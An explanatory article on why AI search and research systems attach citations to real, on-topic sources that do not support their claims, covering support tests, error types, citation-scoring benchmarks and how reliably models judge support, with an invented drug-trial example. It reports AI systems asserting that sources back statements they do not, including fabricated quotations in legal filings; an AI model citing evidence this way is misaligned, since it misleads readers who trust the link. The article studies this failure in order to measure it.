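# Citations That Match the Topic but Do Not Support the Claim

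## What it means for a source to support a claim

An on-topic but unsupporting citation points to a real source on the right subject that does not fully support the sentence it follows. Such citations occur in the answers of AI systems that search for documents and cite them, including chatbots with web search, the AI summaries above Google's results, legal research tools, and deep research agents, which run many searches and write long cited reports. Readers take a number or link after a sentence as evidence for that sentence, but whether it is evidence depends on the contents of the cited page.

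### How a system produces a cited answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches documents for a question, and a language model writes the answer with those documents in its input. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, calls this open-book, in contrast to a closed-book model that answers without retrieved documents. When asked for the year of a court decision, a closed-book model relies on what it learned in training, and for an obscure case it may give a plausible but wrong year. A RAG system first looks up the case in a database and gives the model the record.

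A retrieval component compares the user's question, called the query, with a large collection of texts and picks the closest matches. It may count shared keywords, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then adds the chosen passages to the model's input beside the question, and the model writes an answer using both. For example, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), retrieved 30 passages per question, re-ranked them with another model, and gave the top five to Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG.

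Standard RAG has no built-in way to refer back to the retrieved passages, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers. Developers have to add one, typically by numbering the passages and prompting or training the model to write a passage's number after each statement based on it. The interface then turns the number into a link. Some systems instead write the answer first and then search for a source for each claim.

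When the model writes its own citation markers, it predicts them the same way it predicts words, and the basic pipeline has no step that compares the finished sentence with the cited passage. A reader who follows a link also often has a lot of text to search, because 43% of the studies in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs, while only 12% cite single sentences.

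### The "according to" test

A claim is a single assertion that can be true or false, and a citation ties a claim to a source. A source is topically relevant to a claim if both are about the same subject. It entails the claim if a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Ordinary prose rarely proves anything with strict logic, so researchers use a looser test called support. A source supports a claim if the claim is true according to that source.

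Much of the later work builds on the version of this test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A system outputs a sentence *s* and identifies some text *P*, such as a paragraph of a Wikipedia page. The sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". Annotators are instructed to mark a sentence as not fully attributable if the source supports only part of it, or if the sentence leaves out important context or changes even slight details.

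The hearer has to read the sentence in context. Rashkin and colleagues give a conversation in which a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers "he was 25 years old". No source could support those words alone, because they don't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. The test therefore applies to the explicature, linguists' term for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but can be understood without the context, here "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The date of reading matters too, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others. A sentence that nobody can interpret fails the test without a check of the source. Annotators judged whether they could interpret each sentence with the source hidden, because seeing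 it would have helped them work out what the sentence left unclear.

A source can support a claim without stating it, but it is not always clear how much the hearer may infer. In the Harrison example, the Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release, but not his age at the time. The hearer can work out his age by subtraction, so the claim counts as supported. A harder example is the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on a text that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that the claim is about the theatrical versions.

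The definition leaves such cases to the hearer, who in practice is a pool of raters with different background knowledge and strictness. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) makes the strictness explicit. It defines an evaluator *v* that scores each pair of claim and source, and a cutoff *α*, and accepts the source when *v*(claim, source) ≥ *α*. An evaluator that requires the claim's exact words would reject the source for Harrison's age, while one that tests for entailment would accept it. Any figure for how often citations support their claims therefore depends on the choice of evaluator and cutoff.

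### Five claims about one drug trial

The passage below is invented, as are the drug and the claims that cite it.

> Doctors randomly assigned 412 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure to take telvarine or a placebo for 24 weeks. Systolic pressure fell by an average of 9 mmHg in the telvarine group and 3 mmHg in the placebo group. In both groups, participants who slept at least seven hours a night had lower blood pressure at the end of the trial than those who slept less.

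| Claim citing the passage | Why the topic matches | Does the passage support it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure, 24 weeks of telvarine lowered systolic pressure by an average of 6 mmHg more than a placebo. | Same drug, patients and measurement | Yes. The reader only has to subtract 3 from 9. |
| Systolic pressure fell by an average of 19 mmHg in trial patients taking telvarine. | Same drug, trial and measurement | No. The figure in the passage is 9. |
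| Telvarine lowers blood pressure in adults of every age. | Same drug and effect | Not fully. The trial had no patients under 40 or over 65. |
| Sleeping at least seven hours a night lowers blood pressure. | Same two things, sleep and blood pressure | No. Longer sleep and lower pressure went together, but the doctors assigned people to a drug, not to a bedtime. |
| Telvarine rarely causes side effects. | Same drug, and a usual subject of drug trials | No. The passage contains nothing about side effects. |

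All five claims share their main terms with the passage, so topical relevance cannot separate the good citation from the other four.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two types of citation error that cover most of the cases here. A citation is contradictory when the claim conflicts with the source. In one of the paper's examples, a search engine gave Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31% and cited a page with the figure 3.81%. The 19 mmHg claim is of this type, and a reader who trusts the passage must reject it. A citation is extrapolatory when the source has too little information to confirm or contradict the claim. The paper's example is an answer that put the highest US gasoline price of 2022 at $6.34, in California, and cited a news article that gave the national average but no figure for California. The side-effects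 claim is extrapolatory because the passage gives a reader no basis for accepting or rejecting it.

The every-age claim is harder to classify, because the passage does support it for people between 40 and 65. It could count as partial support under a scheme with a middle grade, but it fails a yes-or-no test. The error in the sleep claim is probably the easiest to miss, because nearly all the claim's words appear in the passage and only one verb is wrong. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale because of distortions like these, in which the source contains the claim but the citing text drops a critical qualifier or changes the claim's direction.

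The extrapolatory label also covers both sources on the right subject that lack the needed information, like the gasoline article without the number, and sources on the wrong subject. One of the test examples Yue and colleagues made for the label pairs the question of which apostle had a thorn in his side with a Wikipedia article on the letter thorn. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) separates the two cases with four labels: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. Citations that match the topic but do not support the claim are either insufficient or contradictory.

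### Related failures

A fabricated reference names a source that never existed, while a dead link leads to a page that has gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes the two by checking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. It estimates that 3–13% of cited links are fabricated, depending on the system. Software can test for both problems without reading the page. An off-topic source exists and opens, but a reader can usually spot it from its title.

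Legal writers make the same distinction between a source that does not exist and one that does not support the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, calls the first failure fabrication and the second misrepresentation, and gives an example of misrepresentation from a real court filing. The filing cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, and quoted it on a lawyer's duty to supervise. The quotation is consistent with principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss, but it does not appear in the opinion.

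Whether a source supports a claim can also depend on how much text the citation covers. Lawyers often cite a particular page, and an opinion may support a proposition even if the cited page does not. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) lists citing the wrong page of the right case as a separate error.

In other answers, the citation is missing or covers only part of the evidence. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses its title phrase for a helpful answer that does not cite complete evidence. It distinguishes this from response failure, where the answer itself is flawed and no complete evidence for it exists. The distinction determines whether to change the citation or the answer. A better citation would fix the side-effect claim if another page of the telvarine report contains the data. But if the true figure is 9 mmHg, the sentence claiming 19 has to change because no citation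 can fix it.

### Truth and support are independent

Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. If a large follow-up study found that telvarine rarely causes side effects, the claim would be true, but the passage still would not support it. If the doctors had misplaced a decimal point and the real fall was 0.9 mmHg, the passage would fully support a sentence giving the fall as 9 mmHg, even though that sentence would be false. Rashkin and colleagues therefore do not judge factuality. They treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to other measures.

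Magesh and colleagues score both properties, which they call correctness and groundedness, and count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. A true sentence with a link to a real, relevant source can therefore count as a hallucination if the source does not support it. One of their examples is an answer from the legal tool Lexis+ AI that relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A reader who checked *Casey* would find the standard there but would be misled about current law.

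A citation that does not support its claim is still harmful when the claim is true, though less so. A reader who needs the citation does not yet know whether the claim is true, and the link looks the same either way.

### A supporting source and a source the model used

A citation can support a claim even though the model never relied on the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In their example, a model is asked for Germany's capital and given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model might answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite the first document because it agrees. That citation supports the answer but isn't faithful, and experiments by Wallat and colleagues suggest that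 this is common in the model they tested. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is on topic but doesn't support the answer. Someone who only wants to check the answer needs support, while faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know how the system arrived at it.

### What readers check

Seo and colleagues argue that these failures are harder to detect than hallucinations because the cited sources are real. The reader has to open the page, find the relevant part and compare it with the claim. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI systems at least monthly. They found that 14 always verified the answers, 39 never did and the rest sometimes did. One person they interviewed took a link as a sign that the system "actually went in and did research". Another would skip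 the check when in a rush.

Browsing records suggest that people check sources less often than "some of the time" might imply. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that, in March 2025, 900 US adults clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had a summary. Many of those searches were presumably trivial, so people may click more often when an answer matters to them.

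Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment in which participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in its replies. Some replies had no citations, some had one or five relevant ones, and some had links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%), by moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. An address can show that a link is on the wrong subject, but not whether the page contains the claim. The experiment treated the top Google results for the text of the answer as valid citations, without testing whether those pages supported it.

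## How citation support is scored

Researchers can score an answer's citations by statement or by citation. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. If an answer has ten statements and only one citation, which fully supports its statement, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%.

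### Recall and precision with human judges

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both measures for search engines that write their own answers. Annotators first remove sentences that need no source, such as questions to the user. Every sentence about the outside world is kept, even "The sky is blue", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be to another. The annotators then apply the "according to" test to all the pages cited for a sentence, as if they were one webpage. Recall is the share of the remaining sentences that pass, and a sentence without a citation fails.

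To measure precision, annotators grade each citation as giving its sentence full, partial or no support. A citation with full support always counts, while one with partial support counts only if the sentence's citations together fully support the sentence and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might credit cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both count because the reader needs both. Precision is (*F* + *P*) / *N*, where *F* is the number of citations with full support, *P* is the number with partial support that counts, and *N* is the total number of citations in the answer.

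Neither measure isolates citations that match the topic but do not support the claim. The "no support" grade includes pages on the wrong subject and pages that contradict the sentence, and recall also falls when a system cites nothing.

### The 2023 audit of four search engines

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines, and 34 annotators graded the answers. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The products have since changed, but the results show that the two measures can differ greatly.

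| System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowers the average recall considerably. The other three systems average 65% recall. Bing Chat had by far the best precision but lower recall than NeevaAI and perplexity.ai.

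Precision was inversely correlated with perceived usefulness (r = −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Calculating the correlation from the table's four rows gives the same value, so it seems to rest on four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. The proposed explanation is more convincing than the coefficient. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of the pages they cited, and a page almost always supports text copied from it. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the sentences didn't help answer the question.

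### The automated version

Human grading is slow and hard to repeat. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with scoring rules) that uses an entailment model as the judge. The model computes φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. Let *s* be a sentence, *C* the set of passages it cites, and concat(*C*) those passages joined into one text. The rules are:

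- recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(concat(*C*), *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(concat(*C* without *c*), *s*) = 1. In words, it fails alone and the remaining citations still suffice.
- precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

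Suppose a system writes three sentences about telvarine, the invented blood pressure drug from the earlier example, and cites four passages, A to D.

1. In a 24-week trial, telvarine lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo did. (Cites A, which gives the trial results.)
2. Telvarine costs less than the older drug corvadine. (Cites B, which gives the price of telvarine, and C, which gives the price of corvadine.)
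3. Telvarine rarely causes side effects. (Cites D, which explains how telvarine acts on blood vessels.)

Passage A entails sentence 1. B and C together entail sentence 2, but neither does alone. D is about the right drug but contains nothing on side effects. Two of the three sentences pass, so recall is 2/3. The first four rows of the table give the precision, which is 3/4.

| Citation | Do the sentence's citations jointly entail it? | Does this one entail it alone? | Do the others suffice without it? | Precision |
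| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A on sentence 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| B on sentence 2 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| C on sentence 2 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| D on sentence 3 | No | No | No | 0 |
| D added to sentence 1 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |

Now suppose that the system also cites D after sentence 1. A still entails that sentence, so recall stays at 2/3. But the answer now has five citations, of which three earn credit, and precision falls to 3/5. (A keeps its credit because it entails the sentence alone.)

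ALCE's term "irrelevant" is a little misleading here, because D is on topic in both places. Only the citation of D on sentence 1 meets ALCE's definition. Sentence 3 has no other citations that could support it without D, so D isn't "irrelevant" there. It scores 0 because the sentence has a recall of 0.

A stricter measure is the share of answers in which every sentence is fully supported. This answer fails because of sentence 3, so it scores 0 with or without the extra citation. The longer the answers, the further this share tends to fall below recall. If sentences failed independently, at 80% recall only about a third of five-sentence answers would be fully supported.

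Copying can inflate ALCE's citation scores, as it seems to have done for Bing Chat. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to that passage, citation recall and precision both reached 98.7%. But those answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's ordinary answers. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

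### Sentences or atomic claims

A citation score can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the system being scored. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, under ALCE's rules and under the paper's own metric. Precision is 39.5% under ALCE and 72.3% under the paper's metric, while recall hardly differs (23.7% and 26.1%).

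The score depends partly on the unit of text that the judge checks. Liu and colleagues and ALCE both use whole sentences. Suppose a sentence cites passage A for the claims that the telvarine trial had 412 participants, lasted 24 weeks and found no side effects, but passage A supports only the first two. The sentence scores 0. If the system splits the claims into three sentences that each cite passage A, the score is 2/3, even though the reader gets the same information.

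Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, make this criticism of whole-sentence scoring. They argue that it penalizes sentences with several claims too heavily and rewards unnaturally short ones. Their framework, MiRAGE, uses a language model to split each sentence into atomic claims that a reader can understand without the context. Each claim inherits the citations of its sentence, and the score is the average support over all claims:

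citation support = (1/*n*) × Σ *S*(*c*, *D*)

Here *n* is the number of claims, *D* is the set of documents cited by the sentence that claim *c* came from, and *S* is the judge's support score. MiRAGE calls this quantity precision, but it is closer to what Liu and colleagues call recall, because the denominator is the number of claims rather than the number of citations.

Martin and colleagues tested the idea on reports that several systems had written from multilingual text sources. They ranked the systems by each metric and compared the rankings with one based on human judgments of whether the cited documents supported each sentence. On a scale from −100 (reversed order) to 100 (the same order), agreement with the human ranking was 79.2 for MiRAGE, which scores atomic claims, and 66.3 for ARGUE, which scores whole sentences. This favors atomic claims, even though the humans also judged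 whole sentences, which if anything should have helped ARGUE. But the two metrics differ in other ways too, so splitting sentences into claims may not explain the whole gap.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can also hide an unsupported one. For example, "Some patients had lower blood pressure because they slept longer" could be carelessly split into "some patients slept longer" and "those patients had lower blood pressure". The trial passage supports both, but neither includes the unsupported claim that longer sleep lowered blood pressure. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences because linguists have no clear definition of a claim, and other researchers can easily reproduce a division into sentences.

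*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the choice of claims matters. It compares experts with the language model that judges ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. At first the experts chose which claims to check, and their choices often differed from the model's. When both checked the same claims in a follow-up, agreement rose to 69% for recall and 75% for precision.

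### One source, several sources or everything retrieved

Sentence 2 of the telvarine answer passes under ALCE because the judge reads B and C together. ARGUE requires each cited document to support the sentence on its own, so the price comparison would fail, although a reader with both pages could easily confirm it. RAGAs, another metric that Martin and colleagues describe, scores faithfulness by checking each claim against all the documents the system retrieved, whether or not the sentence cites them.

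Checking claims against everything retrieved is a reasonable way to find ones the system made up, but it is a poor test of citations because a claim passes even if its link leads to the wrong document. If passage A had a table of side effects, sentence 3 would pass, but a reader who followed its link to D would find no support for it there.

Reading sources together seems the fairest option when a claim combines facts, but it gives the judge more room to fill gaps. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports, tells its judge that joint evidence may support a claim but that it must "not infer missing premises". It also records separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does, so evidence from elsewhere can't make up for a bad citation.

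### Snippets or full pages

ALCE divides its sources into 100-word passages, partly because people can check those more easily, while Liu and colleagues gave annotators the full webpages. The same citation can pass one test and fail the other, because a page might support a claim in its twentieth paragraph when the snippet the system retrieved does not. Checking the full page is the better way to test whether the evidence exists at the link. Checking the snippet comes closer to testing whether the system had that evidence when it wrote the sentence, and gives a better idea of how much work the reader has to do.

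Scoring against a short excerpt can also give a citation too much credit. The excerpt might report that a drug worked, while the next paragraph limits the result to one group of patients. When the input is too long, an automated scorer may never receive the relevant evidence. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring by atomic claims, describes a case in which the joined passages exceed the input limit of ALCE's entailment model.

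Sometimes the judge has no text from the cited source. ScholarQA-CS2 normally requires excerpts, but according to Hwang and colleagues, a citation with only a title can earn half credit. A title rarely shows what a paper found, so this rule gives some credit for a matching topic alone. *CompareDR* has a separate verdict for insufficient material, and its judge is not allowed to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

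### Partial support

A citation that supports only part of a sentence may or may not count towards precision, depending on the scoring rule and the sentence's other citations. ScholarQA-CS2 gives precision credit for full or partial support but requires full support for recall.

| What else does the sentence cite? | ALCE | 2023 search engine audit | ScholarQA-CS2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another source that supports the whole sentence alone | No credit | No credit | Credit |
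| Other sources that support the whole sentence only together | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Nothing | No credit | No credit | Credit |

ALCE gives no credit in the first two cases because its entailment model has only two verdicts, and the sentence still passes when the citation is removed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this falsely penalizes some useful citations. Human annotators who graded the same citations with a "partially supports" option agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's "irrelevant" labels. *ALiiCE* also criticizes the result in the first row. In its example, one source supports a whole sentence and a second supports one claim in it. ALCE treats the second citation as redundant, although a human writer might reasonably include it.

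The bottom row matters most for citations that match the topic but do not support the claim. If the judge finds that a citation partly supports the earlier claim that telvarine works in adults of every age, ScholarQA-CS2 gives the citation full credit for precision, and the failure lowers only recall. An answer can therefore score high on precision under such a rule while overstating many claims.

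### Citations at the end of a paragraph

A system may write three sentences from one source and put a single link at the end. Liu and colleagues note that readers could take such a link to cover all the sentences or only the last one. Their scoring counts a citation only for the sentence that contains it. If the source supports all three sentences, recall is 1/3 under this rule, but it would be 3/3 if the link counted for all of them. Repeating the link after each sentence can therefore triple the system's recall without changing its evidence.

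The paragraph rule has the opposite weakness. If the source supports only the last of three sentences, the link may have been intended only for that sentence, but the judge will count the other two as miscited. The sentence rule would count them as uncited. Recall is 1/3 under both rules, even though only a miscitation sends the reader to a source that doesn't support the claim.

The same ambiguity occurs within sentences. In a sentence about what cups are made of, a writer might put one link after "glass" and another after "plastic". Liu and colleagues attach both links to the whole sentence, and MiRAGE attaches both to each of the sentence's two atomic claims. Either method can therefore miss a link that the writer placed on the wrong half.

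Benchmarks also differ on which uncited sentences count as failures. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives a recall of 0 to an uncited claim that needs a source, but exempts transitions and summaries that follow cited claims. The 2023 audit did not exempt summaries about the outside world.

### A score for research reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes most of these choices differently from ALCE. It contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To score a report's citations, a language model extracts each statement and the web address cited for it. The model merges pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page, so a system cannot raise its count by repetition. Software then downloads the page's text, and the model judges, yes or no, whether the text has enough evidence for the statement.

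For task *t*, let *U* be the number of different statement–page pairs and *S* the number with support. The task's accuracy is *S*/*U*, or 0 if the report has no pairs. The benchmark reports two numbers:

- citation accuracy = the average of *S*/*U* over all tasks
- effective citations = the total of *S* over all tasks, divided by the number of tasks

Citation accuracy is a form of precision. It covers only cited statements, so a report with one well-cited sentence and fifty uncited ones can score 100%. Counting effective citations partly makes up for this, but it favors longer reports. In tests from April and May 2025, GPT-4.1 with web search had an accuracy of 87.8% and 4.4 effective citations per task, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had an accuracy of 81.4% and 111.2 effective citations per task. Although the accuracies look similar, these figures imply very roughly 25 unsupported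 citations in each Gemini report and fewer than one in each GPT-4.1 report.

Citation accuracy is averaged across tasks with equal weight, so a report with few citations affects the score as much as a report with many. If one report has 1 of 2 citations supported and another has 180 of 200, their average accuracy is 70%, even though about 90% of all the citations are supported.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) adopts both of the benchmark's citation measures. These measures use yes-or-no verdicts from a language model, so they depend on how well that model judges support, just as ALCE's scores depend on an entailment model.

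### Why topical relevance cannot replace support

Applied strictly, the rules above give very different scores to the three-sentence telvarine answer:

| Score | Original answer | With D also cited for sentence 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (ALCE) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Precision (ALCE) | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Sentences that each cited source supports alone (ARGUE) | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Statement–page pairs with support (DeepResearch Bench) | 1/4 | 1/5 |
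| Fully supported answers | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Citations on the right topic | 4/4 | 5/5 |

The support scores differ on sentence 2, which reasonable people might also judge differently, but citing D after sentence 3 receives no credit under any of them. The relevance score is perfect in both columns and would stay perfect if the system cited D after every sentence.

An experiment with ALCE shows the same problem in a real system. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without documents. Software then cited, for each sentence, the most similar of 100 passages retrieved for the question. Recall was 26.7%, meaning the cited passage entailed the sentence only about a quarter of the time. When ChatGPT had five passages in its input and wrote the citations itself, recall was 73.6%. The comparison is a bit unfair to the similarity method, because some sentences probably had no supporting passage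 among the 100.

General measures of text similarity are also unreliable substitutes. In the ranking test by Martin and colleagues, ROUGE-L, which counts shared sequences of words, scored 45.9 for agreement with human judgments of citation support. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, scored −11.5. Both compare the answer with a reference text, not with the cited documents.

But some scores called "precision" test for little more than a shared topic. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* labels a snippet relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, and irrelevant if the two are "almost unrelated". The trial passage would count as relevant to the claim about adults of every age. Neither label fits passage D on sentence 3, because the passage is clearly related to the sentence but supports none of it.

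## How reliably entailment models and language models judge support

An automated citation judge can accept a citation that does not support the claim or reject one that does. If it mostly errs by accepting, a study will miss many on-topic but unsupporting citations. If it mostly errs by rejecting, the study will count supporting citations as failures.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

An entailment model is a language model trained on many pairs of texts, each labelled by whether the first entails the second. It takes the source and the claim as one input, scores each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score, without giving reasons.

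A prompted language model gets the same two texts with written instructions and writes its verdict as ordinary text. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o this way. Its prompt suggests the "according to" test, then asks the model to answer only "full support", "partial support" or "no support". Other prompts ask the model to reason before it answers.

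In their basic form, neither entailment models nor language models check each fact in a claim against the source separately. Shared words are a useful clue to support, because a source that supports a claim about a drug nearly always names the drug, but this clue doesn't help when every source under consideration is about that drug. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* describes a typical mistake, in which an answer names a video game's soundtrack and cites a text about the game's designer that mentions the game but not its soundtrack. Judges often accepted such citations, apparently because both texts contain the game's name and the words "video game".

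### An early benchmark

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of claims, sources and support labels, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scores models by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-3.5 reached only about 80% even after extra training on 13,000 of these examples. T5-XXL-TRUE, an entailment model without that training, averaged 72% on four of the datasets and 81% on the other three. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 73% and 79%.

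The two judges have similar averages but make different mistakes. The table doubles the published error percentages because each label makes up half of the examples. The first dataset comes from Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of search engines, and the second, ExpertQA, has questions written by specialists.

| Judge | Audit: unsupported claims accepted | Audit: supported claims rejected | ExpertQA: unsupported claims accepted | ExpertQA: supported claims rejected |
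| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-XXL-TRUE | 32% | 31% | 36% | 55% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 66% | 7% | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 39% | 17% | 53% | 28% |

When GPT-4 answered directly, it accepted two thirds of the unsupported claims. When it reasoned first, it accepted fewer of them but also rejected more good citations. Li and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they gave GPT-3.5 increasingly strict prompts, which mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

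They also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors by hand. In 66% of them, the model missed or misread a detail, or failed to draw an inference that people make easily. For example, it accepted a source describing a man as a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor. Another 26.8% occurred because the annotators had read the whole webpage, while the model got only an excerpt.

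In some of these cases, the label is debatable. For example, one claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, Ireland last appeared at "the finals" 24 years before 2026. Li and colleagues treat the annotators' "supported" label as impossible to reach from the excerpt, but 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so a reader who takes "the finals" to mean the World Cup could well agree with the annotators.

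These models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history. An even earlier result looked better. Yue and colleagues measured about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 on answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but they warned that the result might have been biased because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4.

### Claims that need several facts

The CAQA benchmark, from *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tests whether judges notice that part of the evidence is missing. Software builds each of its 161,174 examples from a database of linked facts, starting with the facts that lead to an answer. To make a partially supportive source (the "insufficient" category described earlier), it deletes one or more of those facts. To make a contradictory source, it replaces the answer with another of the same type. ChatGPT then turns the resulting facts into prose.

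One answer was that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. Its source supports this only partially, because it lists Ledger among the film's stars but doesn't name his character. Judges often treated sources like this as fully supportive. The scores below are F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for GPT-4, the untrained judge that did best on partial support.

| Type of source | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with worked examples |
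| --- | --- | --- |
| Supportive | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Partially supportive | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Contradictory | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant | 0.47 | 0.65 |

People who split 200 partially supported answers into single facts found support for 58% of the facts. GPT-4 found support for 84%.

GPT-4 also did worse when the evidence was spread over several sources. It scored 0.69 when one citation was enough, but 0.45 when the reader had to follow a chain, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. Results like these led Buchmann and Gurevych to build a citation benchmark from questions with known evidence, so that they would not need a judge.

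After training on CAQA, several small models scored above 0.9 overall on it. But one of them, Vicuna-13B, fell from 0.93 on CAQA to 0.38 on 215 hand-labelled examples from the ALCE benchmark. Further training on a few of the ALCE examples raised this only to 0.52. The model had probably learned how CAQA's software makes bad citations, which helps only a little with those that real systems produce.

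### How often people disagree

All these scores treat human labels as correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked that assumption on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. The researchers had already removed statements that nobody could verify, such as ones with an unexplained "this", and statements that closely copied the source.

Four language models judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three further checks tested whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Pairs of annotators then reviewed the 344 examples in which a model's reasoning passed these checks. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 clear model errors. At least 6.7% of the full set was therefore mislabelled, and at least 9.1% was ambiguous. These are lower bounds because nobody rechecked the examples on which the models and the label agreed.

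The first-round agreement between the annotators was 52.4%. This is not a typical rate, since the procedure had selected difficult cases, but it gives an idea of how hard they are. Seo, Han and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example of the question a judge must settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name and the source gives only part of it. Is it the same person? |
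| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has two reasonable meanings. Which one applies? |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The source never explains that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. May the judge know this? |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The source gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. Is that close enough? |
| Other | 2.5% | |

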